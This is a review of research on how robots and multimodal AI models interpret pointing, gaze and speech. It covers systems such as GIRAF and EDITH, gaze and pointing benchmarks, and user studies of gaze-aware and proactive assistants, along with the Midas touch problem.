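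The network identified the right answer 90 per cent of the time. A much simpler method, which first checks whether the hand is pointing and then picks the object nearest a line through the wrist and index finger, scored 89 per cent. The network also depended on angles that the researchers had worked out for it. Without them, its accuracy fell to 71 per cent, although the right answer was among its top two 92 per cent of the time. The simpler method probably did well because the objects were close to the hand, where a small error in direction matters little.

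*Gesture-Informed Robot Assistance via Foundation Models* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes GIRAF, a system that combines pointing with a language model. If a user says "give me that tool" and points, the language model first picks out the tools among the objects in view. The system then extends a ray from the user's index finger and selects the tool nearest to it. It can therefore correctly select a screwdriver even if the ray passes closer to a cup.

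Eleven people used GIRAF to have a robot arm open one of 64 drawers or fetch a tool whose name they might not know. Its success rate was more than 70 per cent higher than a speech-only system's. Lin and colleagues chose tasks that are awkward to describe in words, and gave the system a correct list of the objects that might be present. The robot also moved to its chosen object and asked the user about it before picking it up, which gave it a chance to catch its mistakes. The finger ray would probably do worse at a longer distance, because when the arm is straight it follows the same misleading line as a human observer.

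### When combining cues helps

A helper can also check a gesture against other evidence. Trick, Koert and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Uncertainty Reduction for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, trained four classifiers for a robot that helps someone prepare food. One used spoken keywords, another the end point of a reaching gesture, the third gaze, and the fourth the objects already in the person's working area. Each classifier assigned a probability to each of nine possible requests, such as being handed a tomato or helped to stand up. The system multiplied the four probabilities for each request, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

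Trick and colleagues tested the system on 90 recordings of one person. The gesture classifier was right 86 per cent of the time, the objects classifier 79 per cent, the speech classifier 63 per cent and the gaze classifier 59 per cent. Their combined output was right 94 per cent of the time.

Multiplying probabilities lowers the error rate when the cues tend to go wrong on different occasions. Suppose gaze and pointing each favour paprika over cumin with a probability of 70 per cent, and each is right that often. If their mistakes are independent, then when they agree they are right about 84 per cent of the time, which is also the figure that multiplication gives:

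0.7 × 0.7 ÷ (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

Now suppose the system has recorded the jars in the wrong places, so that both cues always go wrong together. Their agreement then adds no information, and they are still right only 70 per cent of the time, but the system reports 84 per cent confidence. With four such cues it would report 97 per cent. In the kitchen experiment, a fault in the motion-capture system could have affected three of the four cues, because that one system located the person's wrist, their eye-tracking glasses and the objects on the table.

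The system was most certain when it used all four cues, but it was slightly more accurate without speech. With only 90 recordings, the difference could be due to one or two of them. Most of the mistakes involved requests for a bread roll, which the classifiers often confused with a tomato. The combined probabilities for those requests were also less certain, which is reassuring because a robot could have used that uncertainty as a reason to ask.

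The most certain classifier has the most influence even when it is wrong, as also happens when a robot combines gaze with a joystick. Trick and colleagues were looking into adding a measure of each classifier's past reliability.

### EDITH: finding the moment when the cue is clearest

A gesture may last less than a second, but the robot needs much longer to act on it. *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for this problem. The user wears smart glasses that send the robot first-person video, gaze and speech. A multimodal model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, regularly receives the latest 120 frames as a short clip, with a marker showing where the user was looking and captions showing what they said and when.

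The model turns each clip into a list of jobs, which may be empty. Each job consists of a written instruction and a keyframe, the frame the model selects as showing the user's cue most clearly. The jobs enter a queue, and a second model carries them out one at a time by turning the images and instructions into robot movements. Meanwhile, the first model keeps monitoring for new requests.

To stop the second model from relying on only one of its two inputs, Lee and colleagues replaced the instruction in a third of the training examples with a vague one, such as "pick up this one", and blanked out the keyframe in another third.

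They tested the robot on three tasks in which words alone were not enough:

- Serving three of six closely packed muffins onto a plate the user was holding.
- Putting two of five tumblers into different baskets.
- Passing first a particular screwdriver and later a particular metal part to someone assembling a stand.

In the first two tasks users pointed at what they meant, and in the third they looked at it. Four people each did 12 trials per task, which makes 48 trials per task for each version of the system. Two of the four had helped collect the training data. The objects were in new arrangements each time.

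EDITH completed every step in 48.6 per cent of trials, and completed 75.9 per cent of individual steps. Two systems that relied on language without the glasses averaged below 7 per cent. This shows that the cues were necessary, but it shows little about how well EDITH used them, since nobody could tell from "this muffin, this muffin and this muffin" alone which ones the user wanted. A fairer comparison is with a language-only robot that received a full description of each object. It succeeded in 38.9 per cent of trials, perhaps because many of the objects looked alike.

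Another alternative used the same second model as EDITH but chose its keyframes by a rule from an earlier system, FAM-HRI. The rule finds when the user says a word like "this" and selects a frame in which the user's gaze is resting on something. This alternative did better than the others but worse than EDITH, because people tend to look at a thing before they name it.

Suppose a customer says "this" three times, one second apart, and looks at each muffin 0.9 seconds before the matching word. A tenth of a second after the first "this" begins, the customer's eyes are already on the second muffin. With this rule, the robot may therefore serve the second muffin for the first request and the third for the second, even if its eye tracker is perfectly accurate. Subtracting a fixed delay would help only if people always looked ahead by the same amount.

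Lee and colleagues then changed parts of EDITH and repeated the muffin task. Without the keyframe, the success rate fell by 41.7 percentage points. The first model often described the wrong muffin, and even a correct description could confuse the second model if the wording was unfamiliar. A keyframe avoids both problems because it is a real image of the user's cue.

Taking the keyframes from the robot's camera instead of the glasses also cut the success rate by 41.7 points. The first model still found the right moments, but the images no longer showed clearly which muffin the user meant. This is due to parallax, the way objects seem to shift relative to each other when the viewpoint changes. The fingertip lines up with the muffin from the user's viewpoint, as expected from Herbort and colleagues' experiments, but from the robot's side of the table it could be pointing at any of several muffins.

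In a test of distraction, users alternated between reading a text message and asking for a muffin. The success rate of the version with the "this" rule fell from 22.9 to 12.5 per cent, while EDITH did slightly better than before, possibly because the pauses spread the requests out. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the robot could not serve a phone. A user who kept glancing at a muffin they had decided against would be harder to interpret.

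To find out why EDITH failed in about half of the trials, Lee and colleagues had a person supply correct instructions and keyframes in place of the first model. On average, the first model caused more of the failures than the second. Most of its mistakes were keyframes taken slightly too early or too late, especially when requests came in quick succession. The second model sometimes failed when a keyframe showed an unfamiliar view, and in the tumbler task it often handled the objects badly. The first model, Flash-Lite, is small, and Lee and colleagues did not train it for this task, so better keyframes may be fairly easy to get.

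### What to do with the object

A robot that identifies the right object still can't tell from the gesture alone what the person wants done with it. Lin and colleagues give the example of someone pointing at a cup, who may want the robot to pick it up or pour something into it. In EDITH's tasks, users said what they wanted aloud, as in "give me" or "put this tumbler to that basket". In Müller and colleagues' experiment, people pointed because the robot had asked them to, so there was nothing more to infer.

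A cook who silently points at an empty paprika jar gives a robot no such help. Eighteen-month-olds can sometimes interpret a pointing gesture without it by remembering what they were just doing with the person pointing. EDITH's first model processes only the latest 120 frames, so it would have no record of the cook spending the morning looking for a paprika substitute.

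## Benchmark tests of multimodal AI models

The robots described so far worked with a few objects that their designers had chosen. General multimodal models, such as the GPT, Gemini and Claude series, must handle whatever the camera shows. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The scores below come from models released between 2024 and 2026. Because models improve quickly, a low score is only weak evidence about the same company's next model.

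Benchmarks differ in whether a model has to infer where someone is looking or can use a measurement. If the camera is across the room, the model must infer gaze from the person's head and eyes. If the person wears eye-tracking glasses, the camera faces away from their eyes, but the model can receive the measured gaze as coordinates or as a mark on the video. A model could be poor at inferring gaze from a photograph but good at using measured gaze, or the reverse.

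### Seeing where someone is looking

In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested the first of the helper's five questions on its own. They took 1,360 photographs of a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two, three or four objects. Each model had to choose the object he was looking at from a list of the objects' names. The table gives the results for photographs in which he held his head however he liked. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and GazeLLE is a smaller vision model built specifically to find what people are looking at.

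| Objects on the table | GPT-5.2 | GazeLLE | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 78% | 94% | 50% |
| 3 | 46% | 67% | 88% | 33% |
| 4 | 31% | 47% | 76% | 25% |

The human scores come from 59 volunteers who saw similar photographs from a pilot study, with two women in place of the man. The comparison is still reasonable, because GPT-4o, an older model tested on both sets, did about equally well on each. In an earlier round, 94 of 111 models did not do significantly better than chance.

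Zhang and colleagues then tested the effects of head direction and eye direction separately. The man kept his head turned towards one object and moved only his eyes to look at the others. When there were more than two objects, GPT-5.2 chose the one his head was facing more often than the one he was looking at. Moving his eyes further from the direction of his head had no detectable effect on its choices, so Zhang and colleagues classify it as relying on the head alone. GPT-4o did respond to eye direction, but head direction influenced it more.

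Sharper images did not help GPT-5.2 on a sample of 100 photographs, and listing the objects from left to right in the prompt raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points. So the model's main problem was probably not blurred eyes or unfamiliar objects.

This error is consistent, so averaging over more frames would not remove it. It is easy to miss because people usually turn their heads towards what they look at. GazeLLE fell short here, although it had matched human performance on GazeFollow, a collection of everyday photographs.

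Zhang and colleagues suspect that models learn to follow the head from training images in which head and eyes agree. To test this, they fine-tuned GazeLLE, not GPT-5.2, by training it further on 70 per cent of their photographs, and then tested it on others. When the head and eyes pointed at different objects, its accuracy rose from 15.7 to 34.2 per cent. The first figure is worse than guessing, as one would expect of a model that follows the head, and the second is better than guessing. When the head and eyes pointed at the same object, accuracy rose from 62.8 to 70.0 per cent.

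The improvement supports their explanation, but 34 per cent is still a poor score. The same man appeared in the training and test photographs, so the gain might be smaller for photographs of other people.

The general models may have been held back by prompts that told them to answer with a letter and not to write out any reasoning. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning helps with a related task. Its benchmark, EyeVLM, gives a model a photograph and the position of one person's head, and the model has to give the coordinates of the point that person is looking at. When the open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered directly, its estimate of the gaze direction was off by an average of 48.5 degrees. Guiding it through the scene, the head, the eyes and the possible targets cut the error to 33.5 degrees, and adding two worked examples cut it to 30.7.

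Some of that gain may come from working out what a person in the scene would plausibly look at, such as the ball in a football match. This would help less in Zhang's test, where the man at the table had no more reason to look at one object than another.

*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also used photographs from GazeFollow but described the person in words, such as "the man in a black suit". Both teams measured the distance between the model's point and the true one, with the picture scaled to 1 unit wide and 1 unit high.

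| Test | Model | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|---|
| VL4Gaze, December 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.217 |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 0.208 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.143 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning | 0.063 |
| EyeVLM, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 0.164 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.131 |
| | Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning | 0.107 |
| | MTGS, a specialised gaze model | 0.096 |

If a photograph shows an area 2 metres wide and 2 metres high, an error of 0.131 is about 26 centimetres, which is enough to confuse one spice jar with another but not the shelf with the stove. The two sets of figures in the table are not directly comparable, because fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model scored 0.063 in one test and 0.107 in the other. The table therefore does not establish that GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.

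In each test, a fairly small model with the right training beat much larger general ones. This fits Zhang's view that the weakness lies mainly in the training data. It also suggests that developers could considerably improve a model's ability to follow gaze without waiting for a bigger model.

The fine-tuned model's lead in describing what people were looking at in VL4Gaze may be overstated. A larger Qwen model both wrote the reference descriptions and judged the answers, so a Qwen model trained on those descriptions may have scored well partly because it had picked up their style. The lead in locating the target is more trustworthy, because the locations come from GazeFollow's original annotations.

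VL4Gaze also includes questions with no good answer because the description fits several people in the picture or nobody. An assistant that recognises such a question can ask which person the user means. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. GPT-5 scored 0.695 and the fine-tuned Qwen model 0.984, so a model could learn this from examples too.

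In EyeVLM, Wang and colleagues also tested models on pairs of people. On whether two people were looking at each other, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.85, close to the specialised model's 0.90. On whether two people were attending to the same thing, the two general models scored 0.72 and 0.73. These scores are only slightly above the 0.67 that a program would have got by always answering yes, since half of the 1,000 test cases were positive.

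### Finding the object a finger points at

*Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoPoint-Bench, a benchmark of pointing gestures seen from a camera in the wearer's glasses, which can film their hand but not their eyes. Eight volunteers wore smart glasses and pointed at things that interested them in shops, homes, streets and zoos, which gave 1,162 test questions. Another 1,929 came from simulated rooms with a computer-generated hand. The questions don't name the object, as in "What is this?", so the model has to use the gesture to work out which object is meant.

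In April 2026, the four closed models tested scored between 58.8 and 62.7 per cent overall. People scored 95.9 per cent on a sample of the questions, and guessing would score about 30 per cent on the questions with fixed options. Scores differed greatly between the two kinds of image. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0 per cent on the volunteers' photographs but only 56.4 per cent in the simulated rooms. One possible reason is that things people find interesting tend to stand out, so a model can often find them without following the finger.

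Li and colleagues examined 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Most fell into two groups. In one, the model chose something next to the finger instead of following the direction of the point. For example, when a user pointed at a white jacket but the finger appeared closer to a brown one in the image, both models answered about the brown jacket. In the other group, the model ignored the gesture and chose something prominent elsewhere in the picture. In the remaining errors, the model found the right object but answered the question wrongly.

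These errors can lead a model to misread a request and still answer confidently. If a cook points past the salt at the paprika and asks how old "this" is, the model may give a fluent answer about the salt. A cook who doesn't know the right answer may have no way to tell from the reply that it is wrong.

Some questions in EgoPoint-Bench contain a false assumption, for example by asking about a part the object doesn't have. In the simulated rooms, the closed models scored between 36 and 58 per cent on these questions, whereas people got all of them right. So the models often missed the false assumption, and a helper most needs to stop and check in such cases.

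The effect of question wording also hints that the models were not really using the pointing gesture. In the simulated rooms, Gemini 3 Pro was right 51 per cent of the time when the question included "the object I am pointing at" and 60 per cent when it used only "this". A model that followed the gesture should, if anything, do better when the question mentions pointing. However, the different wordings came with different images, so this comparison is only suggestive.

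Fine-tuning on simulated images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 58.3 to 81.4 per cent in simulated rooms, and from 58.1 to 72.0 per cent on real photographs, where this small open model matched Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the reason for the smaller gain on photographs may be that the simulated hand points differently from real ones. The simulator places the hand low in the view and turns it until the index finger aims straight at the object. Herbort and Kunde found that real people tend to put the fingertip on the line between their eye and the target. A model trained on the simulated hand may therefore learn to follow the direction of the finger instead of the line from the eye through the fingertip.

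*Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (Choi, Miles and colleagues, 2026) presents EgoPointVQA, a benchmark that uses video instead of single images. It has 672 questions about 300 clips filmed by people wearing smart glasses. In results from March 2026, GPT-5 averaged 62.6 per cent and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 67.5 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for guessing. GPT-5 was right 75.6 per cent of the time when it had to identify the object and 53.6 per cent when the answer depended on the order of several gestures. The results table has no human score, so some errors could come from gestures that a person would also find unclear.

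Choi and colleagues also tried giving models measurements of the hand. Separate software estimated the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on it, and a small added component converted them into input the model could process along with each frame. In InternVL3-8B, another open model, fine-tuning alone raised accuracy at identifying objects from 66.1 to 68.5 per cent, and fine-tuning with the hand data raised it to 75.0 per cent. Writing the same coordinates into the prompt as text gave 68.5 per cent, no better than leaving them out. So an accurate measurement may not help a model that has not learned to use it.

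They also replaced the 32 evenly spaced frames with hand-picked ones that showed each gesture most clearly. With these frames, the same model without fine-tuning identified objects less accurately (61.3 per cent, down from 66.1). The movement before and after a person points seems to carry information that the clearest single frame lacks. EDITH does pass a single frame to the robot, but the model that chooses the frame has already processed the whole clip.

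*Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a third pointing benchmark, in which the model has to draw a box around the object being pointed at. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. On photographs from smart glasses, people succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 70.1 per cent. A method that made a Qwen model reason about a line extending from the hand reached 81.8 per cent.

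The task was easier than it sounds because the model received the hand's position and a phrase such as "that boy". In up to about a third of the images in the full collection, no two objects were of the same kind, so the phrase alone could have been enough to find the target.

### Using measured gaze to predict actions

The next two benchmarks give models measured gaze and test whether they can use it to understand what the user is doing.

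*In the Eye of MLLM* (Peng, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents EgoGazeVQA, a benchmark built from first-person clips of people cooking, playing games and doing other everyday things while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. It has 1,757 questions, each with five options, about where things were, what happened when, and why the person did something. The models answered without gaze data and with gaze data in three forms: coordinates in the text, a red circle on each frame, and a heat map of where the person had looked so far.

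| Model (2024 to early 2025) | No gaze | Coordinates | Red circle | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5% | 65.0% | 63.9% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 58.3% | 60.1% | 60.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0% | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 54.9% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 51.0% | 55.8% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.7% | 49.5% | 49.7% | 53.4% |
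| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 35.9% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 53.7% |

People who saw the gaze marked on the video scored 83.8 per cent. Gaze usually improved the models' scores, but by only a few points, and the heat map was the most useful version for most of them. MiniCPM-o was the exception, gaining almost 18 points. Most of that gain came from the "why" questions, where it had scored 32.5 per cent without gaze while every other model scored at least 70. It had probably been failing those questions for a reason unrelated to gaze.

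Peng and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-VL-72B estimate the gaze from the video, then use its estimate as a heat map. Its score rose by 1.0 point, compared with 5.8 points when it used the measured gaze. This is a good argument for putting an eye tracker in the glasses, at least for models of that generation.

It's less clear that the benchmark measures an understanding of intentions. Many of its questions are about gaze itself, such as what the person looked at after reading a recipe, so we would expect gaze data to help. The "why" questions come closer to goals, but common sense helps a lot in answering them. One asks why the person shuffled the cards, and the answer is that they wanted a fair game. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 79.3 per cent of these questions correctly without gaze data and 84.3 per cent with a gaze heat map. A multimodal model generated the questions and answers. Annotators checked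 them, but nobody asked the people in the videos why they acted as they did.

The fine-tuning results raise a further doubt. After training on about 500 of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on clips from other video collections rose from 54.0 to 69.5 per cent, with no gaze data in either test. That gain is more than twice what any model except MiniCPM-o gained from gaze data. The model may have learned to guess from the scene where people are looking, or it may have learned what correct answers tend to look like.

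*STREAMGAZE* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) avoids one of these problems by asking what the person did next, which can be checked against the recording. The benchmark contains 8,521 questions about 285 videos of cooking, laboratory work and assembly. A green dot on each frame shows where the person is looking, and a red circle marks the area around it. The latest version includes several models from 2026.

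People predicted the next action correctly 84.0 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest among the models, at 43.9 per cent, followed by Qwen3-VL-8B at 42.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 42.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 24.9 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent if this task had four options, as some others in the benchmark do.

The closed models may have been at a disadvantage because they received only 16 frames. Spread evenly over a minute, those frames would be about four seconds apart. The eyes usually lead the hand by a second at most, so the most informative look would often fall between two frames. A model that processed every frame might do much better without reasoning any better about intentions.

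Some of the scores are also strange. Even with the dot on the frame, GPT-5.4 named the object the person was looking at only 49 per cent of the time in both the easy and hard versions of that task. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did so 73 per cent of the time in both. It seems unlikely that the newer model sees so much worse, so the way it handled the prompt or the marks may have lowered its scores throughout.

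The main results do not show whether gaze helped these models, because all of them received it. Lee and colleagues compared performance with and without gaze only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its average across the tasks was 44.6 per cent without gaze, 42.9 per cent when gaze was given as either text or marks on the frames, and 45.4 per cent with a heat map. Peng and colleagues had similarly found that coordinates and circles did not help this model and that a heat map helped modestly. In both benchmarks, therefore, this small model could hardly use measured gaze in its raw form. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained from all three versions in EgoGazeVQA, so a newer and larger model might well gain more.

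### Inferring goals that nobody has stated

A model can predict a person's next action without inferring their goal. WAGIBench, a 2025 benchmark by Veerabadran and colleagues, tests goal inference more directly. It contains 3,477 recordings of 348 participants acting out scripted situations, such as noticing that an ingredient box is empty. The model has to use the video and, in some situations, other evidence such as sound or calendar entries to infer what the person would want from an assistant in their glasses.

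On the harder multiple-choice questions, people chose the right goal 93 per cent of the time and the best model 84 per cent. When models had to state the goal in their own words, they produced a relevant one only 55 per cent of the time. The 84 and 55 per cent figures measure different things, but a drop is to be expected without a list of options. A short list made the robots' task easier too, and here the options also indicate what sort of goal to consider.

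The 55 per cent figure is more relevant to an assistant because in most applications the user would not supply a list. An assistant that suggested something irrelevant almost half the time would soon become tiresome. The figure describes models from 2025 or earlier, however.

A major advantage of scripting the goals, as WAGIBench does, is that the researchers know the right answer, because each participant had the goal before recording began. In EgoGazeVQA, the answer counted as correct for a question about motives is a model's interpretation that an annotator found convincing.

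But the script also makes the goals easier to infer. A participant who knows that the scene is about an empty box has little reason to look at anything else, whereas real cooks look around idly, change their minds and pursue several goals at once. Some participants may also have acted a little, holding the box up or peering into it for longer than they would at home, which would make an incidental cue more like a deliberate signal. People's score of 93 per cent shows that strangers found these scenes easy to understand, but they may not infer goals as well from an ordinary half-minute in someone's kitchen.

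WAGIBench also leaves out the last of the five questions, whether the person wants help, because its users start every interaction. The participant who looks at an empty box wants something done about it. No recording shows someone looking at the box in the same way but wanting to be left alone, so a model could treat every glance as a request without losing marks.

One StreamGaze task comes a little closer to this question. The model must raise an alert when the user looks at a particular object and otherwise stay silent. People were right 76.5 per cent of the time and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, 64.6 per cent. InternVL3.5-8B raised many false alarms. However, the task names the object in advance, so the model only has to notice the look, not judge whether the user would welcome an interruption.

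Unwanted offers of help do not lower a model's score on WAGIBench, but they could far outnumber useful ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pair of glasses decides once a minute for ten hours whether to offer help, and the wearer wants help on six of those 600 occasions. If the glasses offer help all six times and their suggestions are relevant 55 per cent of the time, they make about three useful offers. If they also offer help on 5 per cent of the other 594 occasions, they make about 30 unwanted offers.

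## Studies of people using gaze-aware assistants

Researchers can't find out whether people want a machine to interpret their glances without letting them try one. Few have done so, and mostly in short sessions. The main studies of gaze-aware and proactive assistants described here took under an hour per person, except for a three-week study of an assistant that does not track the eyes.

### A reading assistant that looks for difficulty

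Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From Gaze to Guidance*, tested an assistant that tries to work out which parts of a text a reader found hard. The reader wears Aria glasses, a research device from Meta with one camera facing forwards and two facing the eyes. Software marks the reader's gaze as a red dot on the forward view and cuts out a small square around it. Every half-second, the multimodal model GPT-4.1 receives the full view and the square and names the word or object under the dot, which produces a timed list of what the reader looked at.

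When the reader finishes, GPT-4.1 receives the whole list and the text. Its prompt tells it to look for repeated looks, returns to earlier sentences, skipped passages and stares into space, then to list any difficulties the reader might need help with. A voice assistant uses this analysis to start a conversation. Its instructions tell it to hedge its guesses and check them with the reader before moving on.

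The comparison version used the same voice assistant, but GPT-4.1 predicted from the text alone what a reader would probably find difficult. Any difference between the versions should therefore come from the gaze data, not from having an assistant.

Danry and colleagues recruited 41 people and analysed the results of 36. Each person read a short passage about inflation and another about plate tectonics, using a different assistant for each passage.

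| Average result | Text-only assistant | Gaze-aware assistant | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 88.9% | 96.3% | Yes |
| Defining a term | 77.8% | 83.3% | No |
| Applying the ideas | 49.1% | 51.9% | No |
| Words the reader spoke | 83 | 57 | Yes, narrowly |
| Rated accuracy of the analysis (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Rated personalisation (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 5.5 | Yes |

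The recall test had only three questions per passage, so the improvement was eight more correct answers out of 108. This improvement would just miss statistical significance after a standard correction for running three learning tests. Readers' sense of how much they understood changed about equally with both assistants, and mental effort and frustration did not clearly fall.

Danry and colleagues think people spoke less because they no longer had to explain where they were stuck. Another possible explanation is that they had less to discuss. In a language model's ratings of the conversations, readers took the lead in 44 per cent of those with the gaze-aware assistant and 67 per cent of those with the other assistant, which fits the first explanation better.

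The accuracy ratings also call for some caution, because the gaze-based analysis listed particular words and the seconds at which the person had looked at them, and such details can make a guess seem well founded. One reader suspected that it was "just listing random things" but trusted it because it was more specific than the other analysis. When readers saw both kinds of analysis side by side for a third passage, 23 of the 36 preferred the gaze-based one. If readers had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 per cent of the time. On the hardest passages the difference in rated accuracy disappeared, perhaps because almost everyone gets stuck on the same terms in an article about topological quantum computing.

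Several readers said the assistant had mistaken rereading or skimming for difficulty. One complained that the passages it flagged "were the parts I understood the best". Another had skimmed a section because they already knew the subject. A third had looked back and forth between two terms to see how they were connected, but the assistant offered to define each one. A fourth had not understood how tectonic plates relate to the asthenosphere, the layer beneath them, and doubted that eye tracking could ever detect this.

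Danry and colleagues suggest that their prompt made such errors more likely by telling the model to search for needs. The prompt allowed the model to report that nothing significant had happened, but did not tell it to consider that a reader might be checking, comparing or enjoying a sentence. This resembles the formal problem of leaving the true goal off the list of possible goals. The mistakes were at least easy to correct, since a reader could tell the assistant that it was wrong.

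In early pilot sessions, the assistant offered help while people were still reading. It often interrupted at bad moments and frustrated them, even when it was right about what they found difficult, so the researchers moved the conversation to the end. Their results support using gaze to choose what to talk about afterwards, but the pilot suggests that choosing when to speak is harder.

### The Midas touch

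When people control a device with their gaze, which Danry's readers did not, looking at something just to see it can also activate it. Jacob (1990) named this the Midas touch problem in *What You Look At Is What You Get*, writing that with a naive design "you cannot look anywhere without issuing a command". He considered it impossible in general to tell a look meant as a command from one meant only for seeing, so he looked for solutions to particular cases.

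Gaze-controlled systems often use dwell time, which means that a look counts as a command only if it lasts long enough. Jacob tried this with a map of ships, where looking at a ship brought up information about it in another window. A dwell of 150 to 250 milliseconds worked very well, because a wrong selection did no harm and the next look replaced it. For selections that were harder to undo, he required the user to press a button. He never found a dwell of more than three-quarters of a second useful by itself. People don't normally look at one spot for that long, and the delay made them suspect the system had crashed.

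*EyeTAP* (2020) lists three other kinds of remedy: following a moving target with the eyes, moving the eyes in a deliberate pattern, and combining gaze with another input such as speech. It also describes a refinement of dwell time for eye typing that requires a longer look to select an unlikely next letter than a likely one, as Bayes' rule would suggest.

Wearers of Apple's Vision Pro headset select a button by looking at it and tapping two fingers together, according to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025). Because selection requires a deliberate tap, they can look around without activating anything.

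*Eyes on Many* (2026) compares these approaches. Thirty people wearing a Meta Quest Pro headset looked at spheres and selected them by pinching their fingers, saying a word or keeping their gaze still (dwelling). Pinching was fastest and dwelling was slowest. Five people complained that dwelling selected things they did not want. Even so, 16 ranked dwelling first, compared with 12 for pinching and two for speaking, and some of those 16 liked not having to move their hands. They might have ranked the methods differently if mistaken selections had real consequences, such as placing an order.

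*The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (Dastgheib and Pourmahdian, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 69 people, that simulated gaze instead of tracking it. Participants used a mouse or trackpad in both conditions. For "gaze", software added delay and jitter to the cursor, while people's eyes remained free to look anywhere. The problem with dwelling appears much bigger in this experiment, with an error rate of 19.1 per cent for dwell selection and 1.8 per cent for clicking, but the results are better evidence about the difficulty of holding an unsteady cursor in place than about the Midas touch.

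Confirming a selection with a pinch can cause errors if the eyes leave the target before the fingers meet or reach it afterward. Collins, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Sticky and Magnetic*, tried to correct these errors with nine experienced users of a Samsung Galaxy XR headset. One version enlarged the area around each target so that near misses counted as hits. Many selections that would have failed now succeeded, but the final error rate hardly changed, apparently because people became less careful and often pinched before their eyes reached the target.

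Another option is to switch the control on only when the user wants it. *VergeIO* (2025) describes glasses that respond when the wearer shifts focus between near and far. While people were eating, the software wrongly detected a command in 2.43 per cent of the short stretches of data it checked. This fell to 0.005 per cent when the software required a raised eyebrow before a command.

All these remedies replace an incidental cue with something closer to a deliberate signal. That suits a person who knows what they want to select, but it gives up the original attraction of a helper that notices the empty paprika jar before the cook asks for anything.

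### Assistants that speak first

Most AI systems still respond only when asked, according to *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field. A proactive assistant offers help without being asked. In *Sensible Agent* (2025), Lee, Li and colleagues describe one they built at Google, which uses a headset's camera and other information about the situation to decide what to offer and how. In a crowded museum, for example, it might show a small icon offering details of a painting, and the wearer can nod to accept instead of speaking.

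Ten Google employees tried Sensible Agent in staged scenes and immersive videos of everyday places such as a gym, a bus and a restaurant. They also tried a conventional assistant that waited for a spoken question. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated mental demand at 21 for Sensible Agent and 65 for the conventional assistant. They preferred Sensible Agent, although exchanges with it took longer (28.5 seconds compared with 16.4) because it made a suggestion and then waited for an answer.

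This result is weak evidence about unwanted interruptions. Participants tapped the headset when they were ready, and an experimenter then started the assistant, so it never had to judge whether the moment was right. The researchers had also asked 40 other people to imagine everyday situations and write down what they would want an agent to do. In 937 of 960 cases (98 per cent), people rated their own idea above the lowest possible score for usefulness. This doesn't show that they would want 98 per cent of the offers a real assistant would make.

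Participants could also answer some prompts by "gaze", which the prototype estimated from the direction of the head. Looking at an option for 3.5 seconds selected it. Five of the ten participants said this sometimes got in the way of reading the options, and they looked away to avoid selecting one by accident. Even a very long dwell time does not solve the Midas touch problem when users have to read the options they are choosing from.

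A proactive assistant might learn from which offers people accept. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) cautions against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference, or every acceptance as proof that the help was useful. For example, a cook who waves away a recipe while busy at the stove may want it five minutes later.

### Stating the intention first

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, describes a laptop assistant that does not track gaze. Instead, the user first types what they intend to do, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make this more precise. Every two seconds, the model compares a screenshot with the stated intention. If the user seems to have been distracted for four seconds, the assistant sends a polite reminder.

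Knowing what the user intends makes their behaviour much easier to interpret. Watching YouTube may be part of studying or a way of avoiding it, and the picture on the screen may not show which. If the user has said they intend to rest, the assistant can treat opening a work document as the distraction. In a test on recorded computer sessions, the clarifying questions raised the model's accuracy at detecting distraction from 80.5 to 87.1 per cent.

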